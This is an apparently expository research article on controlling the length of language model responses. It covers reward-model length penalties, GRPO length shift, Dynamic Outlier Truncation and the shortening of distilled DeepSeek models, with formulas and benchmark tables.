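Developers can correct a reward model for length after training it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes earlier work that removed the part of the score that length predicts, which raised the average result of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by 3.11 points. But Lamparth and colleagues argue that a test on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction works, because a model trained against the corrected reward will write different answers. The same objection applies to DeepSeek's balanced pairs, which balance the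 lengths of the answers in the dataset but not of those R1 wrote during training.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the replies, but it also made the model express more confidence and get fewer trivia questions right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the preference training alone hadn't caused the harm. Part of the explanation may be that leaving out a doubt or a qualification saves tokens. The team also surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases such as the preference for longer replies, and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

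Li and colleagues blame the subtraction itself, since a model can then raise its reward by writing less even if the answer gets worse. They multiply instead:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, l / \bar l}$$

Here $l$ is the length of the response, $\bar l$ is the average length for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, halving an answer of average length raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.53 if the answer was worth 0.8, but only from 0.050 to 0.067 if it was worth 0.1, and not at all if it was worth 0. With this rule, Qwen3-8B's replies on Arena-Hard-Auto averaged 1,178 tokens after training, compared with 1,171 before. A developer can evidently prevent a reward model from doubling the length of a model's replies, but this result doesn't show whether the replies were already too long before training.

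### Longer responses to problems a model already solves

Training with a verifier can lengthen responses even to problems the model already solves. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked maths problems on which all of a model's sampled responses were correct at the start of training. Under GRPO, these problems should have no direct effect on training, because every response earns the same reward and each advantage is therefore zero. Yet the responses got longer during training, on both training and separate test problems. The team calls this a length shift, and also found it when they fine-tuned the same base model on supervised data instead.

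Its explanation is that the model uses the same weights for easy and hard problems. On hard problems, checking and trying again often leads to a reward, so training makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely. These words then become more likely on easy problems too, and each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning. As support, the team found that such words became more frequent in responses to both kinds of problem, especially the hard ones.

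The explanation is plausible and fits the repeated checking that other researchers found on trivial questions, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. The team counted the words per response, so the count would rise with length even if the model used them at the same rate. Some of the easy problems may also have had a direct effect later, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get all 32 responses right about a fifth of the time and could then learn from its occasional wrong responses.

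The team's remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, removes the ends of unusually long responses during training:

1. The model writes 32 responses to a problem.
2. If any response is wrong, the method leaves all of them alone.
3. If all are right, it sets a cutoff at the mean length plus three standard deviations.
4. It cuts any response that exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens, then checks the answer again.

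Suppose 31 correct responses have 500 tokens each and one has 2,000. The cutoff, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 1,330 tokens, so the long response probably loses its final answer and fails the check. Its advantage then falls from zero to about −5.6, and each of the others rises to about +0.2. Training now discourages the long response, although the reward contains no term for length. The rule can only affect groups of at least 11, because in a smaller group no response can exceed the cutoff.

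The table gives accuracy and average tokens for three of DeepSeek's distilled models, trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response and tested with a limit of 32,768.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 | 52.2%, 5,151 | 84.0%, 5,483 | 89.9%, 1,423 |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 | 62.6%, 4,903 | 92.2%, 4,026 | 94.3%, 1,293 |
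| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 | 73.2%, 4,151 | 94.3%, 3,557 | 95.0%, 1,369 |

Most of these large reductions probably don't come from cutting the outliers. When the team trained the smallest student without that step, its AIME responses still shrank by about five sixths as much, to 6,879 tokens, with an accuracy of 51.5%. The rest of the recipe, including the training limit of 8,000 tokens, must account for that drop.

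The students also wrote less on programming questions, although Wu and colleagues had trained them on maths. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, the 7-billion-parameter student's output fell from 3,265 tokens to 2,019, and its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.1%. Wu and colleagues report no lengths for ordinary chat.

### Shortening distilled models

Verifier training lengthened responses in Wu and colleagues' first experiment and shortened them in the second, even without the outlier cuts. This is probably because the first experiment began with a base model, while the students in the second had already learned to write R1's long traces.

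Other groups also found that distilled models' responses became shorter after training without an explicit length penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained models with a verifier and a limit of 4,096 tokens, but a limit that tight itself penalizes length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, allowed about 32,000 tokens, and responses to MATH and AIME problems still became shorter. They suggest that the models' responses were longer than necessary because the models had been distilled but not trained with reinforcement learning, or that the training problems were too easy. The average would also fall if training made wrong responses rarer, because wrong responses tend to be longer.

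Arora and Zanette's main experiment added a penalty. A wrong response gets no reward, and a correct one of length $l$ gets

$$R = 1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - \text{mean}(l)}{\text{std}(l)}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct responses to the same problem, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct response of average length receives a reward of 0.90. A correct response one standard deviation longer receives 0.85, and one that much shorter receives 0.95. Responses to a hard problem can stay long, because the penalty compares them only with other correct responses to that problem.

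The pair trained DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for just 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. The larger model's responses became about 50% shorter on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% shorter on MATH with a 1% loss in accuracy, and 16% shorter on AIME with slightly higher accuracy. The original model wrote more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?", even though R1's dataset included short traces for such sums. After the training, it answered within a few tokens.

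Reinforcement learning worked better here than other kinds of later training. Arora and Zanette also fine-tuned the students on their shortest correct responses and, separately, trained them on preference pairs that favored the shortest correct response over the longest. Both methods seemed to do worse than stopping the original model at a token limit.

A small change in the algorithm can make the penalty harmful. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every response to a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest response has an advantage of

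$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

The division cancels $\alpha$, so even a tiny penalty has as strong an effect as a large one. Arora and Zanette therefore left out the division. When they put it back, both length and accuracy fell rapidly.

This may explain some poor results that Li and colleagues got with the same penalty. They compared several methods after 800 steps of training.

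| Length control | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| Li and colleagues' multiplication | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

A penalty 20 times as large changed the length on MATH-500 by only 6%, as one would expect if GRPO had cancelled most of the difference. The damage was also worst on the easier test. A model often gets every sampled response to an easy problem right, which leaves only length to compare.

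The limit of 4,000 tokens did little harm on MATH-500 but caused a large loss on AIME. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes such losses to poor optimisation rather than to simple limits, and reports cutting length by over 70% with higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version, it still scored below the original model, with 50.6% on AIME 2024 compared with 55.1% for DeepSeek's student, though it used only a quarter of the tokens. Any model presumably needs some minimum length for a given problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once training pushes answers below the length a model needs.

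### Whether easy removal shows where the length came from

The length of a distilled model's responses can still change. It probably falls quickly because the model already writes some short correct responses, and reinforcement learning only has to make them more likely.

A penalty acts on what a model writes, whatever the cause, so this evidence doesn't show that the length came from the training traces. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty shortened the replies of an ordinary chat model, and Li and colleagues' rule held back length that a reward model would otherwise have added. Both would presumably work on length from R1's traces too.

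How much a model shortens without a length penalty might be more informative. If Arora and Zanette are right that distillation left excess length, the same training should shorten a distilled model more than one that learned to reason at the same length through reinforcement learning alone. They didn't run that comparison. A fair comparison would use equally accurate models, since a model with more wrong responses has more room to shorten.

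It is equally unsafe to conclude from a finished model's brief answers that its reasoning traces never made it verbose. Later training may have removed the verbosity, as it did in the distilled students after 100 steps.
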